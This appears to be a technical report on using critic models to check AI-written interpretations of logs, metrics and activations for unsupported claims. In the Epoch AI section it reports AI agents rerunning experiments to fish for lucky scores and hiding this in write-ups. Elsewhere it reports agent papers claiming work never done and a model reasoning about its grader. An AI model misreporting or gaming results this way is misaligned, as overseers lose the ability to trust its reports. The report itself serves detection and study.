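# Using a critic model to find unsupported claims in AI readings of system data

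## Readings, critics and altered data: the basic set-up

System data are the records a system produces of its own operation. A web server logs each request it handles, a pump in a factory reports its temperature every few seconds, and a neural network computes long lists of numbers, its activations, as it processes an input. Such records are tedious to read by hand, so engineers and researchers now often give them to a large language model and ask it to explain them in ordinary prose. The model usually returns a clear, confident paragraph, but the data may not support it. There are two main ways to find out. One is to have a second model check each statement in the paragraph against the data. The other is to alter the data, ask again, and see whether the paragraph changes.

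In this report, the *reader* is the model that receives system data and writes an interpretation of them, called the *reading*. A *claim* is one statement in a reading that someone can check separately. The *critic* is a second model, or a second call to the same model, instructed to find claims that the data do not support. A claim is *unsupported* if the supplied data neither contain it nor justify it, whether or not it is true. An *altered-data baseline* is the result when the reader receives scrambled, swapped or random data, or no data.

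*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes two readers of this kind already in use at Westermo, a maker of industrial network equipment. When a nightly test fails, the system fetches the logs of the devices involved and writes a report with the most likely cause, a confidence level, and separate fields for unverified assumptions and missing information. Developers also train natural language autoencoders to describe another model's activations in English. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors commonly use them on new models before release. During the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, they revealed cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own output mentioned. An engineer at Westermo can check a report by looking at the log, but nobody can check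 a reading of activations that way because the data are long rows of unlabelled numbers.

### One day of a web service

Suppose that a web service records two figures every hour for a day: its error rate, meaning the share of requests that fail, and its memory use. Between 12:00 and 15:00 the error rate rises from 0.2% to 3.1%, and memory use climbs steadily. The data contain nothing else. In particular they contain no record of deployments, the moments at which engineers put a new version of the software into service. The reader receives the table of figures and writes:

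> The service came under strain in the early afternoon. The 11:40 deployment introduced a memory leak, which steadily increased memory use and caused errors. The error rate rose from 0.2% to 3.1% between 12:00 and 15:00.

(A memory leak is a fault in which a program keeps memory it no longer needs.) An engineer on call would welcome this paragraph because it suggests a clear remedy, undoing the 11:40 deployment. The paragraph contains seven claims.

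| Claim in the reading | What the metrics contain | Should a critic question it? |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate rose from 0.2% to 3.1% between 12:00 and 15:00 | Both values, at those hours | No |
| Memory use climbed steadily | The hourly memory figures | No |
| The service "grew strained" | Rising errors and memory use, but no measure of strain | Yes: what would count as strain? |
| There was a memory leak | A climb that a leak could produce, as could heavier traffic or a filling cache | Yes |
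| A deployment took place at 11:40 | Nothing | Yes, before anything else |
| The deployment introduced the leak | Nothing | Yes |
| The leak caused the errors | Two figures that rise in the same hours | Yes |

The two claims that survive could have been copied from the table, and everything that made the paragraph useful to the engineer was in the other five.

Some of those five are worse than others. The leak is at least a guess based on something in the data, but the deployment has no basis there, and hourly figures cannot give a time like 11:40. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, lists deployment and change records as optional inputs to a diagnosis, alongside the logs, and this reader did not receive any. The sentence about the deployment is therefore a confabulation, meaning fluent, plausible detail that has no basis in the data but that the reader presents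 as if it came from them. It might still be true, since new releases do break things and a file somewhere else might show one at 11:40. But neither the reader nor a critic that sees only the same table could confirm it from that table.

The example is invented, but Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test 48,000 times in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. They turned logs, metrics and traces (records of calls between components) from two web applications with known faults into alerts, and asked six openly available models for the cause. They identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure in the answers, and the 11:40 sentence contains two of them. One is "fabricated evidence", where the model asserts alerts, metrics or logs that the evidence does not include. The other is "spurious causal attribution", where the model asserts a causal link that neither the alerts nor the map of the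 system supports.

Riddell and colleagues counted the failures by having GPT-5 judge 3,073 of the answers, which makes it a critic as the term is used here. Weakly supported claims about a single suspected cause, a group that includes both of these failures, were the most common on average. The models in that experiment are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current models, though the kinds of failure have changed less.

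### Why fluent prose is no evidence

The paragraph about the web service sounds like something a competent engineer would write, but it would sound that way whatever had happened to the service. Developers train a language model to produce a plausible continuation of a text, which may not be a true one. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that when the model does not know the answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and confident. Engineers have written many incident reports in which a new release leaks memory and requests start to fail, so the reader would write something similar about many services with rising error and memory curves.

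Exact detail is no better a sign that a claim is supported. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking a model for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues partly blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits ignorance. These guesses are often specific, such as "September 30" when the honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". A model reading system data could similarly write "11:40" when the data supports only "around midday".

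Benchmarks of incident diagnosis show that AI models can favour a familiar explanation over the actual cause. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), AI agents (models that choose and run their own tools) sometimes inspected the relevant measurements and still attributed a busy loop or an artificial delay to "resource saturation", a stock diagnosis. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes an incident that affected file uploads. The model named the right feature but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue, when the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers. The automatic scores rated this wrong answer highly because they count words shared with the correct answer. The right sort of wording can also mislead a human reader.

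### Two questions

There are two things one might want to know about a reading, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

1. Do these data support this claim?
2. Would the reading have been different if the data had been different?

The critic addresses question 1 by checking a claim against the data and returning a verdict. Critics have become much better at related work. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested automated checkers on errors in policy-evaluation papers. The first "reasoning" models detected around 30% of the errors. By July 2026, about eighteen months later, the best model detected 99%, on test cases with a single error each.

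Even a critic that caught every error could not answer question 2, because that question concerns readings the reader has not written. To answer it, somebody has to give the reader different data and have it write a new reading. For the web service, this could be the metrics of a quiet day, when the error rate stays at 0.2% and memory use is flat. If the new reading also describes a strained service and a leak from a late-morning deployment, then the reader did not get those phrases from the data on the first day either.

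A reading can get past a critic while depending very little on the data, and it can also depend on the data while making an unsupported claim. An example of the first is "Error rates and memory use varied over the day, and the afternoon deserves attention." A critic will accept the first half, since the figures did vary, and may well not object to the second, but the reader could produce that sentence for nearly any service on nearly any day. An example of the second is a reading that attributes a rise in errors starting at 09:00 to an 08:40 deployment that the reader invented. That reading depends on the data because the reader placed the deployment according to when the errors began.

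Riddell and colleagues found evidence of that second pattern when they also withheld one type of data at a time. Without metrics, the models' accuracy in locating the fault typically fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without logs, the models became worse at naming the type of fault. Without traces, they often did better, apparently because the traces distracted them. So the models were using the metrics and the logs, even though the judge in the same study found that weakly supported claims were widespread. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about readings of text and activations: an explanation that contains false claims can still help a monitor pick the right account from several candidates, as long as its true claims are the ones that distinguish that account from the others.

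The two problems also call for different responses. An editor can delete an unsupported claim and keep the rest of the reading. If the reading hardly changes when the data change, little of it is worth keeping, and it makes sense to stop using that reader for that kind of data.

### A recent case from Epoch AI

A test published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026 suggests that even the strongest models still have these problems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that they gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a new technique for training language models. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. The system data here are the scores and logs of the training runs, and each model is the reader of its own experiments.

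Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement. Both models reported inflated results in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing and for some of the metrics.

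Owen and Bye add that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but the write-ups left out that the methods were unhelpful, borrowed from earlier work, or both. This case is harder than the 11:40 deployment because a critic that looks up the reported score in the logs will find it. The unsupported claim is that the technique produced the score. To see that it is unsupported, the critic needs the record of every run, including the ones the write-up omits. Question 2 also exposes this fault, because with as many reruns and no new technique, a lucky score would probably have turned up anyway, and the agent could have written much the same report.

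This was one task and two write-ups, so it cannot establish how often such things happen. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger count. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers that followed up on published or recent scientific work, and 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. Only three agents passed on any paper: GPT-6 Astra on 11 of its 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, which raises some concern about bias. In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a model from another company regraded 30 of the papers. It passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, but ranked the companies' agents in the same order.

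Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did appear in the agent's files, but they belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only searches the files for the reported value accepts between 87% and 95% of such numbers, so a critic has to establish which run a number came from before it can call the claim supported.

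## What makes a claim unsupported

A claim is supported if it appears in the data, or if it follows from the data alone or from the data combined with assumptions stated in the reading. Any other claim is unsupported, even if it is true.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, propose testing a claim by putting "according to the source" in front of it and asking whether the whole sentence is accurate. The source can be an article or a table. Given a paragraph with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, "he was 25 when it came out" passes, although the paragraph never mentions his age. "According to the metrics, a deployment took place at 11:40" fails, even if an engineer remembers making that deployment.

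A supported claim can also be false. Suppose that a bug makes the web service's error counter count every failure twice. The table then shows an error rate of 3.1% at 15:00, when the true rate was about 1.5%. A critic should still accept a reading that reports 3.1%, because the fault is in the data. Rashkin and colleagues likewise leave the quality of the source to a separate check.

A claim can fit the topic of the data and still be unsupported. A report on rising errors might include the claim "Response times doubled after lunch." This seems plausible because services with errors often slow down, but the table contains no response times, and they may have stayed flat all day. Readings of activations can contain the same kind of mistake.

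### Contradicting the data and adding to them

"The error rate fell after noon" contradicts the table, while the 11:40 deployment adds something to it. Research on automatic summaries distinguishes these two faults. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls an error *intrinsic* if the summary misuses material from the article, and *extrinsic* if it adds material the article does not contain. One article in the paper described Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London. A summary that called him the former mayor contained an intrinsic error, and a summary that changed Zac Goldsmith's name to "Nigel Goldsmith" contained an extrinsic one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the definitions that became standard, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic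 one cannot be verified from it.

The terms have since changed in meaning. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) uses "extrinsic" for errors that arise when someone asks a model about things missing from its training data. The words "contradicts" and "adds" are harder to misunderstand than the older terms.

Whether a claim contradicts the data or adds to them can depend on what the data are supposed to cover. The claim that there was a deployment at 11:40 adds to the data if the reader has only hourly metrics, but contradicts them if the reader also has a complete list of the day's deployments and that list is empty.

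Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every definition of hallucination depends on choices like this one. Whoever sets up a check must decide what counts as the reference, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. In their example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but is right about the world, so someone who studies summaries would call it a hallucination, while someone who studies general knowledge would call it correct.

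The paper's definition of hallucination is narrower than "unsupported". A text counts as a hallucination only if the reference contradicts at least one of its claims. Claims that the reference cannot settle are "unknown". The invented deployment is unknown when checked against the metrics alone, so it would not count as a hallucination, which is the wrong result for an engineer about to undo a deployment.

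### Why "confabulation"

Contradiction and addition describe how a claim relates to the data, while confabulation also concerns where the claim came from. A reader that reports the 14:00 figure as the 13:00 figure has contradicted the data, but it still took the figure from the table, whereas the 11:40 deployment has no source there.

The term "confabulation" comes from medicine. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Korsakoff first described confabulation in patients with amnesia, and in 1901 Bonhoeffer described a "confabulation of embarrassment", in which invented memories fill a gap. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, whose memory suffered after damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry had been married for 30 years but said it was four months. When asked how he then had four children, he said, falsely, that they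 were adopted. Henry was not trying to deceive anyone, and his second answer was a sensible attempt to reconcile the first with having four children.

Most confabulations are just as plausible. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and that a neurologist had noticed that he had problems too. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing, and would have had to know MG's circumstances to catch the error. Similarly, a reader needs the metrics to see that the claim about the deployment is unsupported.

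Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word for what language models do, because a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus and language models have no sensory experiences. They make things up, which is closer to confabulation. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* objects to both words, because "confabulation" also presumes an agent with some attitude to the truth. This is a fair warning about the metaphor, but it doesn't affect the definition used for readings, which concerns only the text and its basis in the data.

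Older clinical definitions require a confabulation to be false. Michaelian (2016) argues in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* that they should not, since the same process can produce a true memory or a false one. In some experiments, psychologists lead people to "remember" being lost in a shopping mall as children. If one of those people had been lost in a mall, the memory would be accurate and still a confabulation. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* also rejects the requirement, and so does Bortolotti, who prefers to define confabulation by its lack of grounds. Similarly, if an AI makes up a deployment at 11:40 when reading system data, the claim is unsupported even if a deployment did happen then.

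*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A reader that answered 11:40 on every attempt would not be confabulating in that sense, even if that time was wrong.

### A ladder of claims

Claims differ in how far they go beyond the data, and so in the evidence they need. The table below lists them from closest to the data to furthest beyond it, with examples from the web service.

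| Kind of claim | Example | What would support it | Verdict, given only the hourly metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the data | The error rate was 3.1% at 15:00 | The entry for that hour | Supported |
| Computable from the data | The error rate rose more than fifteenfold | A calculation that anyone can repeat | Supported |
| Inferred with a stated assumption | If traffic held steady, more requests failed at 15:00 than at 12:00 | The data plus the assumption, which request counts could confirm | Supported, given the assumption |
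| Causal | The memory leak caused the errors | Out-of-memory messages from the failed requests, or errors that stop when an engineer frees memory | Unsupported: the data show only that both figures rose |
| Evaluative or metaphorical | The service was strained | A stated standard, such as a limit of 1% on failed requests | Unsupported until the reading gives a standard |
| About a hidden state that no record can settle | The service had been on the brink of failure all morning | Nothing that anyone recorded or could now record | Cannot be settled |

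The ladder shows what evidence to look for, and a claim on any rung can be unsupported. The claim of an 11:40 deployment is on the lowest rung, because a deployment is an ordinary event that a log would record directly. It is unsupported because there is no such log.

For a computable claim, a critic should redo the calculation and also check that it is the right one. For example, the reader cannot work out the error rate for the whole day from this table, because the table does not show how many requests arrived each hour. Suppose 100,000 requests arrived in one hour, when 0.2% failed, and 10,000 in another, when 3.1% failed. The average of the two rates is 1.65%, but only 510 of the 110,000 requests failed, which is 0.46%.

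A good critic distinguishes weak assumptions from strong ones. The claim that more requests failed at 15:00 than at noon doesn't require steady traffic. It only requires that traffic hadn't dropped to about a fifteenth of its noon level, which an engineer would probably have noticed. If the reading omits this assumption, the claim is still unsupported as written, and the critic should name what is missing.

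This table can't show a memory leak, but a snapshot of the program's memory could. Nobody can now check the service's condition that morning, though. An engineer could have tested it by sending extra traffic, but nobody did, and a test today would show only its current condition. The critic should not call a claim false when nobody can evaluate it. Liu and colleagues recommend marking such claims as unknown or ambiguous, and the critic can help by advising the reader to leave them out.

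*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar scale for summaries and defines its steps in logic. Let D be the document, E knowledge of the outside world, and s a sentence in the summary. The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies".

- *Explicitly supported*: D ⊨ s, and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D.
- *Implicitly supported*: D ⊨ s, but something in s has no such equivalent.
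- *Out-dependent*: D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do.
- *Fabricated*: D and E together do not imply s, and D does not contradict it.
- *Contradicting*: D ⊨ not-s.

A sentence is out-dependent if it is correct but confirming it requires a fact missing from the source. For example, an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus mentioned that he had collected six green jackets, and a summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. That is correct, but only someone who knows what the jacket stands for can confirm it. Annotators who chose this label had to cite a reliable web page containing the missing fact. Of 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries, 61% were explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported, 9% out-dependent and 12% fabricated.

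Ding and colleagues have no separate step for causal claims. They hardly need one for news summaries, because a summary can repeat a cause that the article states. A table of metrics contains no stated causes, so any causal claim in an AI's reading of it is the AI's own inference.

*HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen frontier and open models in artificial worlds where the testers could look up the truth. The frontier models made almost no mistakes about what they observed directly, but they still made mistakes about what they had seen earlier and what an event would lead to. This suggests that a critic's time is better spent checking claims about earlier observations and consequences than rechecking figures against the table. The models also relied on what something in the world told them over what they had observed, so a model reading a log might rely on a stray comment over the figures next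 to it.

### Hard cases

A paraphrase of the data can be a supported claim. "About one request in 32 was failing by 15:00" restates a 3.1% failure rate and needs no further evidence. "The service was failing by 15:00" could mean that some requests failed or that the whole service was going down, and about 97% of requests still succeeded. Ding and colleagues label such sentences ambiguous. They found one in a summary about a chemical plant, relocated "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supported 2007 as the date of the protests but not of the move. A critic should give both meanings, identify which one the data support, and return the sentence for rewriting. It should also reject a paraphrase that misleads by leaving out context, as Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to do.

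A claim can attach a correct number to the wrong quantity. In "By 15:00, 3.1% of users were seeing errors", the number comes from the table, but it is a percentage of requests, and one user whose browser keeps retrying can make hundreds of requests. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an article described a coming fight as José Aldo's eighth defence of his title, and the summary credited the eighth defence to the challenger, Conor McGregor. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found many such errors in papers written by AI agents. The critic should mark these claims "unsupported" and state what the number measures.

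Readers also drop hedges. Suppose an automatic alert in the data reads "possible memory leak", and the reader writes that there was a memory leak. Liu and colleagues treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as separate claims. A critic that reduces both the alert and the reader's sentence to "memory leak" will find a match and pass the sentence. It should instead mark the claim as unsupported at that strength and restore "possible".

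The causal claim in the web-service reading rests only on timing. Memory use and errors rose in the same hours. This could happen because a memory shortage made requests fail, because heavier traffic caused both, or because the errors came first and failed requests piled up in a queue, taking up memory. Hourly figures cannot show which happened. The critic should keep "both rose between 12:00 and 15:00" and reject as unsupported the claim that a memory shortage caused the errors.

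People make this kind of mistake about their own choices. Bortolotti describes a study in which Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but when asked why, they mentioned qualities such as softness or colour. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the shoppers had no access to the real cause and so gave what would normally be a good reason for choosing stockings. Similarly, a memory leak is normally a good explanation for a service failure.

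### Statements that fit any data

The claim "Error rates and memory use varied over the day" is supported but useless. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, showed how readily people accept statements of this kind. He gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a personality test, and a week later handed each a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch consisted of the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", which came largely from a newsstand astrology book.

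The students rated the sketch from 0 to 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of about 4.3. They also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 of the 13 on average. The test had played no part in the sketch, yet 38 of the 39 students rated it 4 or 5, compared with 34 for the sketch. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4.

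Psychologists now call this the Forer effect or the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum. Dickson and Kelly, who reviewed the later studies in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (1985), argue that people accept the statements because the statements fit them and they have nothing to compare the statements with, not because they are gullible, as Forer thought. In two of the studies they review, researchers asked students separately whether a description was accurate and whether it was unique to them, and the students could tell the difference.

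A critic that checked claims one at a time would not have exposed Forer's sketch. Forer found that overall ratings mislead more than statement-by-statement checks, but his students still accepted about ten of the thirteen statements, and they were mostly right to. The correct verdict on such a claim is "supported but uninformative". To reach it, the critic has to identify what data would make the claim false. "Varied over the day" would be false only if both figures stayed perfectly flat, which almost never happens in a real service.

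### How strict should the critic be?

The hardest disagreement is over interpretation. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply the "according to" test strictly, without assuming anything beyond the text. If a critic does the same to the web-service reading, it removes the mention of the deployment but also that of the possible leak, leaving the engineer with two sentences that repeat the table.

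Complete strictness may not be possible. In another example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the checker has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the version shown in cinemas. Rashkin and colleagues leave such judgements to a "generic hearer". Ding and colleagues object that real checkers know different things, so a golf fan and someone who has never watched golf will disagree about the green jackets.

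Maynez and colleagues take the lenient view that additions are acceptable if they improve a summary and are true given the document and background knowledge. For instance, the article about the London election did not mention the year, but the journalist's own summary correctly gave it as 2016. However, their results weaken the case for this view. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries they studied contained hallucinations, most of the hallucinations were additions, and over 90% of the additions were wrong.

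The models in that study date from 2020 or earlier, and current ones know far more about the world. That knowledge helps much less with system data, because a model cannot learn from its training what happened to one company's server at 11:40 this morning. The argument for leniency is therefore strongest for public facts and general engineering knowledge, and weakest for particular events inside the system.

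The critic also cannot judge a claim by whether the user would welcome it. An engineer looking for a quick fix would welcome the 11:40 deployment as an explanation, whether or not the data supported it. Ding and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, FaithBench, for its "benign" label, which covers hallucinations that background knowledge supports and that a reader finds "acceptable or welcomed". They consider this label too subjective to apply consistently.

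A middle course is to keep the interpretation but label it as an inference and name its assumptions. The web-service reading might then become:

> The error rate rose from 0.2% to 3.1% between 12:00 and 15:00, and memory use climbed over the same hours. If traffic was steady and no cache was filling up, we can infer that a memory leak is a likely explanation for the increase in memory use. Request counts and cache sizes would test this. The data contain no record of deployments.

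This keeps the useful idea and tells the engineer what to look at next. But a reader that learns to write "inference" or "possibly" in front of a sentence could bring back the deployment claim ("possibly an 11:40 deployment introduced a leak"), and the critic would have no grounds to flag it. Liu and colleagues run into this problem too, because on their account "X is likely true" can't be checked unless the model makes it falsifiable, for example by writing "X is 70% likely". Even then, the events of a single afternoon can't prove the 70% wrong. Somebody would have to collect many such claims and check whether about 70% of them were true.

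The objection is a good one, but it applies mainly to labels that nobody checks. A critic can require that the assumption be something an engineer could verify, and that the claim follow from the data and the assumption together, but not from the assumption alone. The inference about the leak passes, because without the climb in memory use there would be nothing to explain. "Assuming that an 11:40 deployment introduced a leak, the deployment is to blame" fails, because it would follow whatever the table contained. A claim hedged only with "possibly" also fails, because it states no assumption.

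It is less clear that critics can spot an inference the reader has not labelled. Ding and colleagues asked several models, including GPT-5, to sort sentences using their scale, and the models mostly classed the out-dependent sentences as faithful to the document, perhaps because they supplied the missing fact themselves and treated it as part of the document. Those models are now more than a year old, but a critic with the same tendency would infer a leak from rising memory use, for the same reasons as the reader, and accept the leak as if it were in the table.

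## How a critic agent checks a reading

A critic splits a reading into separate claims, finds the data that each claim depends on, and redoes any calculations. It then copies out the evidence, gives each claim a verdict and reports the results.

Researchers began checking long texts this way around 2023, when Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which breaks a text into short facts and counts how many a reference source supports. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) describes this as the typical way to evaluate long answers, although researchers rarely specified how to split a text or check the pieces. Others trained models specifically to criticise. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), for example, is a version of GPT-4 trained to find errors in code, partly using programs into which people had deliberately inserted bugs. Most of the critics described below are general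 models that follow written instructions. Their developers put more effort into keeping context when they split a text, leaving arithmetic to programs, and grading how far a claim overstates its evidence.

### From a paragraph to a list of verdicts

A claim has to keep any detail that affects its verdict. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of John Smith, who expressed support for government regulations while on a podcast about electric vehicles. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks like a complete claim, but a checker might find that he opposes regulating AI and mark it false. Similarly, "Memory use climbed steadily" could be correct about the afternoon, but a critic that looked at the whole day would reject it if memory use fell in the evening. The paper's system, Claimify, adds missing context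 in square brackets, as in "Memory use climbed steadily [between 12:00 and 15:00]", so that people can see what it inferred.

It is less clear how small the claims should be. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into one claim per state, but that someone could keep splitting until they reached "California exists". Splitting can also lose the links between events. If a critic splits "the deployment introduced a memory leak" into "there was a deployment" and "there was a leak", it drops the claim that the deployment caused the leak, which is the one an engineer would act on. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) addresses this by identifying the relationships in a sentence before splitting it.

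Claimify discards sentences that are too ambiguous to check. This makes sense for a fact-checker with a lot of text to cover, but a critic should keep them and report them as ambiguous. Otherwise a vague claim such as "the service came under strain" would stay in the reading unflagged.

Next, the critic looks for the data that would confirm or refute each claim. A day of hourly metrics fits in one prompt, but a month of logs may not. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which checks reports written from web pages, cuts the pages into chunks of 15 sentences and gives the checker the five most relevant. A search like this can miss the passage that matters. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a system that checks whether scientific papers represent their references correctly. On 100 test claims, the small model GPT-5.4-nano gave the right verdict 59% of the time when it received the relevant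 passages, and 54% when it received the top three from the system's own search.

Searching for relevant passages also doesn't work for claims about a whole dataset, because any row could disprove "the error rate never exceeded 4%". *Evergreen* (2026) checks such claims by running queries over the records. Its test datasets contained over 1,000 reviews each, so people couldn't check every claim like "all reviews are positive" by hand.

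The critic should use code for arithmetic, which takes almost no time. The program in *VERITYGATE* (2026) checks model-written explanations against structured data, and typically takes about nine microseconds for an explanation with 14 claims.

Choosing the verdict is usually the hardest step. The RefVerifier system found claims almost perfectly but picked the right verdict from four options only 71% of the time. It was often too cautious, choosing "partially supported" for 25 of 118 claims that a human annotator had marked "supported".

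The critic's verdicts depend on how its instructions define the labels. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) includes a prompt for checking claims against a clinician's summary, with the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "not addressed". A plausible claim that the summary doesn't mention is "not addressed", which is the right label for the 11:40 deployment. A claim is "contradicted" if it states as certain a finding that the summary raises only as a possibility. That is reasonable when a clinician chose the word "possible" after examining a patient. It is too strong for an automatic alert that reads "possible memory leak", because the alert does not rule out a definite leak, so "not in the data" is a better label for system data.

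### A critic's instructions and output

The instructions for the web-service example might read as follows:

The critic agent receives a table of system data with labelled rows and a reading of that table. It checks the reading against the table only, without using general knowledge to decide whether a claim is plausible. It first splits the reading into claims that make sense on their own, keeping times, quantities and degrees of certainty, and puts any context it adds in square brackets. It treats "A caused B" as a separate claim from A and from B. For each claim, it finds the rows that could show the claim to be true or false, or writes "no rows" if there are none. It redoes every calculation in code, checks that it is the right calculation for the claim, and copies the relevant entries exactly. It then chooses a verdict. A claim is *supported* if it is in the data or follows from the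 data and any assumption the reading states, *contradicted* if the data rule it out, and *not in the data* if the data neither establish it nor rule it out. A claim *cannot be judged* if it is too vague to test or no record could settle it. If a claim is not supported, the critic names a record that would settle it or suggests a wording that the data support. If a supported claim would fit almost any data, the critic adds "uninformative". The critic does not look for a minimum number of faults, since a reading may have none.

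Suppose that rows R12 to R15 contain the figures for 12:00 to 15:00. The error rates are 0.2%, 0.9%, 2.0% and 3.1%, and memory use is 4.1, 4.9, 5.8 and 6.6 gigabytes (GB). A good critic would return something like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The error rate rose from 0.2% to 3.1% between 12:00 and 15:00 | R12: 0.2%; R15: 3.1% | Supported | None |
| 2. Memory use climbed steadily [between 12:00 and 15:00] | R12–R15: 4.1, 4.9, 5.8, 6.6 GB; hourly increases of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 GB | Supported | None |
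| 3. The service came under strain in the early afternoon | R12–R15: rising errors, but the reading gives no standard for strain | Cannot be judged | State a standard, such as a 1% limit on failed requests |
| 4. There was a memory leak | R12–R15: a climb that a leak, heavier traffic or a filling cache could produce | Not in the data | Get a snapshot of the program's memory |
| 5. A deployment took place at 11:40 | No rows | Not in the data | Check the deployment log |
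| 6. The 11:40 deployment introduced the leak | No rows | Not in the data | Remove unless claims 4 and 5 hold |
| 7. The leak caused the errors | R12–R15: both figures rise | Not in the data | Look for out-of-memory messages from failed requests |

> Two of seven claims are supported. Check claim 5 first, because an engineer might undo a deployment on the strength of it.

The verdicts "not in the data" and "cannot be judged" both mean that a claim is unsupported, but they require different fixes. A deployment log could settle claim 5, while claim 3 needs to be rewritten.

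### Choices that change the result

A developer must decide whether the critic should be the same model as the reader. Song (2026) compared several arrangements in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song then ran 900 reviews and scored them by F1, which is high only when a review finds many of the planted errors and reports little else.

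| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% |
| Opus 4.6 in a new session | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.6 in the session where it wrote the piece | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.6 reviewing a second time in the same session | 21.7% |

Only the repeated review differed significantly from the review in a new session. The other model was more useful as an addition. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by Opus 4.6. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain might come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. Opus 4.6 did better on code, and GPT-5.4 on tutorials. Song used an automatic matcher, which relied partly on keywords, to identify the errors each review had found, and did not check the matches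 by hand. It therefore seems sensible to choose a strong critic first and add a second model if the budget allows.

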